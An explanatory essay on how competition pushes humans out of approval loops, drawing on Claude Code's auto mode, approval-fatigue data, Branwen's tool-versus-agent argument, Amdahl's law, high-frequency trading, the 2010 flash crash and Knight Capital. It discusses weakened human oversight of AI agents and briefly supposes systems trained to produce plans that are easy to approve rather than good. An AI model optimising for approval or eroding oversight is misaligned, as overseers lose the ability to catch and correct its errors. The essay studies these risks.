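# Competitive pressure to remove humans from AI decision loops for speed

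## The argument that faster rivals push humans out of decisions

Many AI systems can work out what to do next but cannot do it until a person agrees. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Until August 2026, its default settings for individual subscribers required users to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a programmer with these settings asks the agent to repair a broken payment page. The agent reads the code, finds a likely cause, prepares a change to one file and asks for approval. If the programmer is at lunch, the agent waits until they return. Once they approve the change, it may work for another minute before it has to ask again.

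A long-running argument in the debate about AI safety holds that companies, traders and armies will drop human approval when waiting for it puts them behind faster rivals, even if they would have preferred to keep it. On this view, having machines propose actions and people approve them is only a stage on the way to machines that act alone. Whether this is right matters because many plans for keeping AI safe rely on a person checking what it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out, for instance, that the European Union's AI Act treats effective human oversight as a main safeguard.

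### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary comes from the debate about robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted such weapons by how much a person has to do before they fire, and the same three positions fit any system that acts:

- A human is *in the loop* when an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it.
- A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
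- A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no person can step in before the action takes effect.

The borders between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. A supervisor with two seconds to object to something that takes ten seconds to understand is on the loop in name only, and Human Rights Watch counted weapons with such limited supervision as fully autonomous. A briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2013) also noted that the US directive on these weapons uses the same term, "autonomous weapon system", for weapons that a person supervises and weapons that nobody supervises.

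The *approval step* is the point in a process where a person must say yes before the next action. It adds to the *latency*, the delay between an event and the response to it. People also contribute *persistence*, which is less visible. They notice that a task is unfinished, restart it and give the next instruction. An agent that stops after each piece of work depends on someone's persistence even if nobody has to approve anything. A person and an AI system, such as the programmer and the coding agent, form a *human-AI composite* when they pursue a goal together and the person supplies the goal, the persistence or the approval.

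### Tools and agents

The dispute about whether such composites can last goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent, acting in the world to reach its goals.

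His counterexample was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a *tool*. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows a person the result, with information such as the likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. A very capable AI could then be extremely useful while people still made every decision about what happens in the world.

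People had already told Karnofsky that somebody would build the agent version to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He accepted that this might happen, but replied that a programmer greedy and shortsighted enough to ignore ordinary caution probably wouldn't use the institute's safety theories either. In his view, the sensible remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also allowed that a tool that gathers data might skip particular human reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This would remove humans from the loop more slowly than a race for power would, and it could happen without greed.

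Some readers thought ordinary usefulness would be enough to push humans out of decisions. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the essay, listed automatic cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles as areas where speed and ability give people strong reasons to let machines act. The commenter predicted that tools would not remain just tools for long.

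The best-known version of that reply is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues both that agents will learn better than tools and that they will win economically. The economic argument is the one that bears on human approval, and its premises are roughly these:

1. As the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step comes to determine how long the whole process takes.
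2. AI keeps improving, while a person needs about as long as before to read a proposal and decide. The person therefore becomes the slowest step.
3. In markets and in war, a slower process is a serious handicap. The better the AI gets, the more an organisation gains by replacing the person, even with a machine that is worse in other respects.
4. The person's corrections lose value. People who mostly accept a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them, and at some point they cause more errors than they catch.
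5. Users want results more than advice. An investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that is good for a few microseconds.
6. People differ in what they prefer, so some will choose agents, and everyone else then has faster rivals.

Branwen concludes that people will systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. The examples include high-frequency trading, where a program runs at half its possible speed if a person accounts for half the delay, and computer-assisted chess, where human partners at first chose the moves but later made them worse.

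The claim about speed can be true while the claim about lost value is false, because a very slow person may still catch errors that are worth the wait. There is also little in the argument about the harm from uncaught errors. A firm that saves ten minutes a day but loses its customer database once a year is worse off. Branwen concedes that legal rules, fear of rare disasters and worries about failures that hit many systems at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there."

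That concession leaves a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that competition always pushes against the approval step. It is hard to dispute but also hard to test, because any case where people stayed in the loop can be explained by saying that something else pushed harder. The strong claim is that this pressure usually prevails, so human approval is temporary. This claim could turn out to be false, and what has happened in markets and armies is evidence for or against it.

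### The arithmetic of a slow step

The claim about slow steps comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that designers should keep improving single processors, because adding more processors does nothing for the part of a program that has to run in sequence. In its modern form, Amdahl's law is:

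S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is how many times faster the whole process becomes, p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Removing a step altogether is like making it infinitely fast, so p/s becomes zero and S = 1/(1 − p).

If a machine works for 54 minutes and a person then spends 6 minutes reviewing and approving the result, review takes up 10% of the 60-minute cycle. Removing it makes the cycle 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast. Branwen puts the gain from eliminating such a step at no more than 10%, which is slightly too low. Many managers would accept the slower cycle to have a person check the work.

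Now the machine part becomes ten times faster and takes 5.4 minutes. The person still needs 6. The cycle takes 11.4 minutes, review accounts for 53% of it, and removing review would make the cycle 11.4/5.4 = 2.1 times faster. The reviewer is exactly as quick and as careful as before, yet keeping the reviewer now costs more than half of the possible speed. One more tenfold improvement makes the cost extreme:

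| Machine work | Human review | Whole cycle | Share spent on review | Effect of removing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 min | 6 min | 60 min | 10% | 1.11 times faster |
| 5.4 min | 6 min | 11.4 min | 53% | 2.1 times faster |
| 0.54 min | 6 min | 6.54 min | 92% | 12 times faster |

The example assumes that review always takes 6 minutes. A faster machine may produce more material to read, which would make review take longer. Better summaries or automatic tests might shorten the review.

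The example also assumes that the delay on each decision matters most. Often an organisation cares more about how much gets done in a day, in which case a reviewer can check one job while the machine works on the next. At 6 minutes each, one reviewer can approve ten jobs an hour, and two can approve twenty. Adding reviewers costs money, but it keeps people in the loop. It doesn't shorten the 6 minutes that each job spends under review, however. Hiring can therefore make up for slow approval at a company that builds websites, at least for a while, but it can't help a trader who has to reach a price before anyone else.

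The same arithmetic applies to persistence, an agent's ability to keep working without new instructions. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then sits idle for 10 until somebody notices and types the next instruction. An agent that kept itself going would be 1.5 times faster. If the agent becomes ten times faster, it works for 2 minutes and idles for 10, so keeping itself going would make it 6 times faster. In practice, approval and persistence are linked. Anthropic said one drawback of its cautious default was that users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep needing their approval. Removing the approval prompts therefore also removes a reason for the user to be present. If the agent then keeps itself going, a crude safety check is lost, because the task no longer ends by default when nobody restarts it.

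### Why the human share may be hard to remove

Amdahl's law can also support a more comfortable conclusion for people who want to keep humans involved. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats human judgement as the part of the work that more and better agents cannot speed up. The model divides a task into E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects mistakes and breaks the work into pieces, and each of these has some average cost per decision (c_v, c_c and c_d). Total human effort is then:

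H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better agent shrinks the four numbers in the bracket, but doubling the task still doubles the human effort unless all four reach zero, at which point effort stops growing with the task. The model therefore has no middle stage in which human effort grows more slowly than the work. In a simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and effort still rose in proportion to the size of the task. The simulation illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because Liang's assumptions already imply the proportionality, as Liang acknowledges. An agent that learned what the person wanted during a task would break the pattern, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

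Liang also shows why removing the checks too early can be a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. A person has to check about every 22 steps for the work between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. At 99.9% per step, a check every 223 steps is enough. Checks should become less frequent as agents improve, which fits Branwen's prediction, but a firm that removes them at the 99% stage will get faster results and see most of its 100-step jobs fail.

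Branwen and Liang can both be right, because Liang asks how much human effort a good result requires and Branwen asks how much human effort a competitor will accept. Where a program can check its own output, as with routine code that comes with tests, both amounts are close to zero and little is lost when the person leaves. The problem arises when a good result still needs the person but a competitor will no longer accept the delay.

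### What can happen to a human step

Under this pressure, a human step can disappear, become a formality, move or stay. Claude Code already provides small examples of all four outcomes.

When the step disappears, the system acts without anyone's approval. An *automatic limit*, a rule people set in advance that blocks or halts an action without anyone deciding at that moment, may take over part of the job. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users. In "auto mode", a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones) checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users of the mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. These users chose to switch it on, so some of the difference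 may come from who they are.

*Nominal approval*, often called rubber-stamping, means that a person still says yes but lacks the time, information or attention to change the outcome. Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, which proves little on its own because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact gap deserves some caution, because the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects and Anthropic was defending a decision about its own product. But refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and low stakes alone would not explain that decline.

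Mitchell and colleagues connect this pattern to older research on automation. Repeated requests produce "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook problems it has not flagged, makes this worse. They also draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practised and informed its operator is when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers count a tired user's approval as a success and train on it, they may end up with systems whose plans are easy to approve instead of good. An organisation can truthfully report that it has a human in the loop even after review has become a reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies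 whose agents work with other companies' agents, warns that this can happen long before any particular failure exposes it.

The human step can also move earlier or higher, so that people approve a plan or set limits on what the system may do instead of approving each action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which routine work runs without interruption inside a declared "envelope". The system pauses at checkpoints people chose beforehand, and when its behaviour looks unusual or its costs build up. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, so the rejection rate measures engagement more than safety. Plan approval also has a built-in weakness,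 because the person agrees before anyone knows what the agent will encounter.

People sometimes keep the human review step even when removing it would save time. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent write all his code in auto mode, often with three or four sessions open at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking its work piece by piece. Auto mode would save him time there too, but a mistake would affect another team.

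## Stock trading: how a race for speed removed people from individual orders

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, is one of Branwen's main examples of people being removed from a decision, in this case whether to send, change or cancel a single order. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that people on trading floors and at dealing desks still handled most financial transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. Most of the major markets are now almost entirely electronic, and programs compete over millionths of a second.

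### How an exchange decides who comes first

Most exchanges use a *continuous limit order book*. A limit order gives a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept, such as "buy 1,500 shares at $100.02 or less". The order book is the list of unfilled orders. If it holds offers to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01 and another 1,000 at $100.02, the new order buys the cheaper 1,000 first. It then buys 500 at $100.02, starting with the oldest offer.

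Orders and cancellations reach the exchange as messages. Throughout the trading day, the exchange's computer handles the messages about a given stock one at a time, in the order they arrive. Trading floors used versions of the same rule, but people could not apply it as precisely. The computer handles a message first even if it arrives only a millionth of a second before the next one.

Speed matters most to market makers, the firms that keep offers to buy and sell open so that other people can trade when they like. They earn the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between their buying price and their slightly higher selling price. When news raises the value of a stock, a market maker's offer to sell at the old price becomes too cheap, so the market maker tries to cancel it while other firms try to buy. Even if they all saw the news at the same moment, the exchange handles one message first. *Latency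 arbitrage* is the profit from being first to trade at a price that public information has made out of date.

### One trade, step by step

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) is the best-known analysis of this race. The main example in a 2013 draft is a pair of securities that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One is a futures contract, which trades in Chicago and gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. The other is SPY, a fund whose shares trade in New York at about a tenth of the index. One futures contract matches 500 fund shares, and the two prices should move together.

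Suppose the futures price rises by 0.25 points, the smallest step it can take:

1. The fund's price in New York has not moved yet. Even light needs about 4 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to get there from Chicago.
2. A trading firm's program detects the rise. It sends one order to buy fund shares at the old price and another to sell futures at the new price.
3. The market maker offering the fund shares has detected the same rise and sends a cancellation.
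4. The New York exchange handles whichever message arrives first. Suppose it is the order to buy.
5. The trading firm has bought at the sellers' price in one market and sold at the buyers' price in the other. This costs it half the spread in each, or about 0.175 points altogether.
6. It keeps 0.25 − 0.175 = 0.075 points, which is $3.75 per futures contract. With four contracts and 2,000 fund shares, it makes $15.

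These numbers are close to typical. The median opportunity between 2005 and 2011 involved four contracts and was worth 0.08 points, or $16. But about 900 opportunities arose on an average day, and Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated the total for this one pair at roughly $75 million a year.

Market makers cannot escape by buying equally fast equipment. If N equally fast firms react to the news, one of them is trying to cancel and the other N − 1 are trying to buy, so the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N. With six firms that is five times out of six. Market makers cover the loss by charging everyone a wider spread. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, gives the condition that determines how wide:

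λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

Here s is the spread, λ_invest is how often ordinary investors come to trade, λ_jump is how often public news changes the value, and J is the size of the change. The left side is what investors pay through the spread. The right side is what trading firms can gain from stale prices, counting only changes large enough to cover the cost of trading. In the model, firms keep spending on speed until the spending equals this gain, so investors pay for the whole race. The firms would be better off if they all stopped, but any one that stopped alone would lose to the others.

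### Shorter opportunities, steady profits

Budish, Cramton and Shim examined millisecond records of every change in the two order books from 2005 to 2011. They looked for moments when the gap between the futures price and the fund price moved far enough from its recent average to cover the cost of trading. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 points, except during the 2008 financial crisis, when it was somewhat higher. The number of opportunities rose and fell mostly with how much prices moved.

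Competition kept raising the speed a firm needed to collect this profit, though it should ordinarily have worn the profit away. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

This is close to what Branwen's argument predicts, with every firm forced to match the fastest. But the study is weak evidence that the race pushed people out, because the typical opportunity was already too short for people in 2005, the first year of the data. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a light. The study covers competition between machines, after people had already left this particular trade.

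Cost may partly explain why people left. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading became cheaper as markets went electronic, and that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Programs that could do a dealer's routine work for less money would have replaced many dealers even if speed had not mattered. Still, the time left for a human response kept shrinking. In 2005, price changes in the futures and the fund had to be measured over about 2.6 seconds before their correlation reached 0.5 (1 would mean they moved in perfect step). By 2011, 0.14 seconds was enough.

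### The races in London

Ordinary market records leave out the losers of a race, because an order that arrives too late does not change the order book. Aquilina and colleagues instead used data that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained every message between traders and the exchange about the 350 largest listed companies, including the exchange's replies to firms that were too late. There were about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

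The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. For an average company among the 100 largest, they found 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

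All the races in one such stock took up about 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms had more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses. The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races were worth roughly £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

The worldwide figure is the least certain of these. Aquilina and colleagues obtained it by applying a rate from nine weeks of trading in London to trading volumes elsewhere, without adjusting for differences between markets. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion and exclude bonds, currencies and futures. The share of trading that happens in races also depends on how a race is defined, from about 10% with a very short time window to 44% with a window of 3 milliseconds. Even the low end is hard to reconcile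 with an industry lobbyist's 2016 claim that widespread latency arbitrage is "a myth".

People are too slow to take part in these races. In the same data, the fastest firms took about 29 microseconds to respond to a message from the exchange. A person takes about 7,000 times as long to press a button, even without reading anything first. If one of these firms required a person to press a button before each order, that person would account for more than 99.9% of the delay, and by Amdahl's law the firm would lose nearly all the benefit of its fast equipment.

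The number of decisions would also rule out human approval. London had about 71,000 races a day in the stocks studied. Approving one order per race, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 200 hours per trading day, with only about £2 at stake in each race. Mistakes on single orders cost little, and firms tolerate many of them. About a fifth of races had lost money, judged by the price one second later. The expensive errors come from a faulty program that repeatedly sends bad orders, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

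### Taking away the reward for speed

Being first is profitable in stock trading because of a rule that could be changed, so the case is weaker support for the argument that competition removes people than it first appears. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive during each interval without showing them to other traders. It would then execute all trades at the single price where the number of shares people want to buy matches the number on sale.

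A small speed advantage is then worth much less. Suppose one firm is a millisecond faster than its rivals. If news arrives early in the interval, everyone has time to respond, including the market maker, who can cancel. If it arrives at the very end, nobody can respond until the next auction. The faster firm gains only when news arrives in one particular millisecond of the 100-millisecond interval, so its advantage matters 1% of the time. In general, an advantage of δ in an interval of length τ matters for a fraction δ/τ of the news.

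Even in that one millisecond, the fast firms have to compete on price. Suppose a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at $100.00 when several fast firms learn that the shares are worth $100.10. In a continuous market, the first firm to arrive buys them at $100.00. In an auction, the firms outbid one another until the price is close to $100.10. The market maker gets roughly the new value, which leaves almost no profit to race for.

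A *speed bump*, a short delay that the exchange imposes on messages, can have a similar effect if it delays some messages more than others. For example, the exchange can give the market maker a head start by delaying orders that would take an existing offer, but not cancellations. An equal delay for every message would leave the same firm in front.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by about 17%. This prediction is based on data from a continuous market, and nobody has yet tested it by switching a large exchange to frequent auctions. Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and trading partners easier to find, as Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. A British government report in 2012 dismissed frequent batching as "unrealistic and draconian",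 though Budish, Cramton and Shim complain that it gave little explanation. Much of the evidence against continuous trading also comes from Budish and his co-authors, who advocate frequent auctions.

### Why exchanges have kept the race

Large US stock exchanges already open and close the trading day with auctions. These auctions accounted for about 17% of the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange group's markets in 2015, based on figures compiled for *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024). Between the opening and the close, however, all 13 US stock exchanges still used the continuous order book in 2020, according to an earlier version of that paper.

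Speed bumps have made a little more progress. The Investors Exchange won approval as a US stock exchange in 2016 with a design that addressed some kinds of latency arbitrage. The small Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a lopsided speed bump that would have addressed the problem comprehensively. Larger exchanges opposed it, and the Chicago exchange was bought by the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, which withdrew the proposal in 2018. Futures and metals exchanges have also proposed delays.

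Budish, Lee and Shim think the main obstacle is that exchanges make far more money from selling speed than from trading fees. Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space for trading firms' computers next to their own, while their trading fees average about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. In 2015, the three big US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from speed, at least three times what they made from trading fees during regular hours.

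In Budish, Lee and Shim's model, a single exchange that switched to batch auctions would attract traders and make a good profit, but its rivals would then copy it. Once several exchanges ran auctions, competition would push their trading fees to zero, and none of them could sell speed any more. All the exchanges therefore do better if none of them switches. Investors would gain from a change, but each loses only about 0.005 percent per trade under the current system, too little for most to campaign against it. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that regulators could encourage an exchange to switch first by protecting it from imitators for a year or two. The US regulator has invited proposals, including batch auctions for rarely traded stocks, but has not required anyone to adopt them.

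The race for speed therefore gives only qualified support to the strong claim that competition usually ends human approval. Competition among trading firms made microseconds valuable under a rule that people wrote and could rewrite. The rule survives partly because the organisations best placed to change it profit from the race. The pressure for speed is thus less inevitable than Branwen's argument suggests, but no easier to remove.

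### What people still decide

Slowing the market to one auction every tenth of a second would not bring back human approval of each order, because a person who took five seconds to consider an order would miss 50 auctions. Some economists in the late 1980s and 1990s proposed auctions only a few times a day, which would leave time for people to review what their programs were about to do. Budish, Cramton and Shim, though leading critics of the speed race, rejected such a large change because of possible side effects, such as effects on markets in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset).

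People now make earlier and broader decisions. A fund manager may decide to buy a million shares and let a program split the purchase into small orders. At a high-frequency firm, people choose which strategies to run, write the programs, and decide whether to pay for a faster link or put a program directly into hardware. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled staff may be the most important investment in the race for speed.

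Those people also decide how carefully a program checks its own orders, and competition affects that decision. Budish, Cramton and Shim point out that checking for errors takes time. If a firm usually wins by 5 microseconds, a 10-microsecond safety check will make it lose many races. The same pressure that made human approval impossible gives firms a reason to weaken the automatic limits that replaced it. Checks by the exchange are harder to skip. In London, every order passes through the exchange's own risk checks before it can trade, so a firm can't get ahead of its rivals by skipping them.

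## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: what replaced human approval in markets

When programs send orders without human approval, a mistake can spread through a market before anyone understands it. This happened in the United States in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, and again on August 1, 2012, when a software error nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital.

### Twenty minutes in May

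On the afternoon of the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It then recovered much of the loss and closed 348 points down. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the US futures regulator investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report at length.

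Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting buy orders for it had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell further. The regulators noted that a customer making such a large sale can choose how much human judgement to involve by giving it to a broker, entering the orders by hand or using a program. The fund used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the same fund entered some orders by hand and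 used programs that also took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The crash in the E-mini developed as follows:

1. High-frequency trading firms and other buyers took the first contracts. The fast firms built up a holding of about 3,300, close to the most they normally kept.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the fast firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding. They were now selling alongside the fund, and the price fell by about 3%.
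3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Each extra 10,000 contracts of volume led it to sell another 900, even if the same few contracts were changing hands repeatedly.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.
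5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic triggered the pause. Many traders leave "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, the exchange halts trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt. The market then reopens with an auction at a single price. Critics of the speed race would like to use similar auctions throughout the day.

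A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing, but it is very long for a program that reacts in microseconds. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause worked, but this is only one event, and the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. The fund's program kept running until about 2:51 p.m. and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising, so the market could absorb sales of this size once enough buyers had returned.

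### When people took over again

People played a larger part in the second crisis, which hit the prices of individual stocks. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, leaving staff to decide whether to resume trading. Staff wondered whether the price data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual stocks. Others offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number left the market.

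With so few real offers left, some orders traded against "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers used to meet a formal duty to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

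Each firm's pause was sensible on its own. The machines stopped and people thought before continuing, which is what a human in the loop is supposed to achieve. But when many firms paused at once, hardly anyone was left to trade with. Human judgement helped to end the crisis, though it was too slow to prevent the worst trades. Buyers and sellers returned once they had checked their data and systems, and most prices were normal again by about 3 p.m.

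### The dispute over the fast firms

CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected to the regulators' emphasis on a single sale. It replied, as quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Even while the fund was selling, its orders were less than 9% of the volume.

That comparison is misleading, because volume counts a contract again every time it changes hands. The number of contracts other traders were willing to keep is more informative. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) used confidential records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, covering more than 15,000 accounts. It defined high-frequency traders as the 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000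 contracts. With the slower market makers included, the total was at most 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Other buyers had to take the rest, and too few arrived in time.

Whether the fast firms made the crash worse is harder to settle, and the paper's wording changed over the years. The December 2010 draft concluded that they appeared to have deepened the fall. A 2014 version said that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The final version's abstract makes only the narrower point that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

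These statements are compatible. For each second of the three days before the crash, the researchers compared changes in the fast firms' holdings with changes in the price, then tested whether the relationship was different during the crash. The relationship changed for the slower market makers but not for the fast firms, which tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell. A fast firm would often take the last few contracts at one price and then post an offer at the next. On a calm day, this brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. On May 6, the same kind of trading used up buy orders when there were hardly any left.

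The records contain only completed trades, so they don't show how many offers the fast firms withdrew. This is an important gap because missing offers caused the crisis. But if the firms' orders were normal, a person approving them one by one would have had little reason to refuse any. The unusual decision was the fund's own choice to sell 75,000 contracts without regard to price.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

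The failure at Knight Capital began inside one firm, which handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, for itself and for customers. One of its programs, a router, filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back nine years.

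In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on August 1. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

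Knight's technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. On that server, the setting still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and, long after filling them, kept sending orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million.

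The price also moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got much worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Did Knight have too few people in the loop?

Branwen, who argues that competition favours autonomous agents, describes Knight as a firm with too few humans in its loop. This fits what happened before the market opened. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required it. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that either a second check of the installation or a procedure for handling the e-mails could have prevented the disaster.

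Neither precaution would have slowed Knight's trading. A second check of the eight servers would have taken place before trading started, without delaying any order. Deadline pressure may have played a part, since the SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on July 3, but the SEC did not blame the failure on a rush. Knight is thus weak evidence that competition for speed forces firms to drop human checks.

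Once trading began, inadequate controls and monitoring became a bigger problem than the shortage of people. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. The tool they were watching had no automatic alerts and relied entirely on people. It did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made them hard to trace.

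Knight had also given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

Knight's staff were on the loop, but they lacked the information and instructions to stop the router in time, and another person watching would have lacked them too. At 1,500 trades a second, people could not have approved every order the router sent. Having them approve the 212 customer orders would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with those orders.

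An automatic limit could have stopped the error much sooner. For example, the router could have compared the orders it sent with those it had received, or shut down when Knight's total position passed a set amount. Knight knew how to build such limits, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that stopped automatically if they lost too much money.

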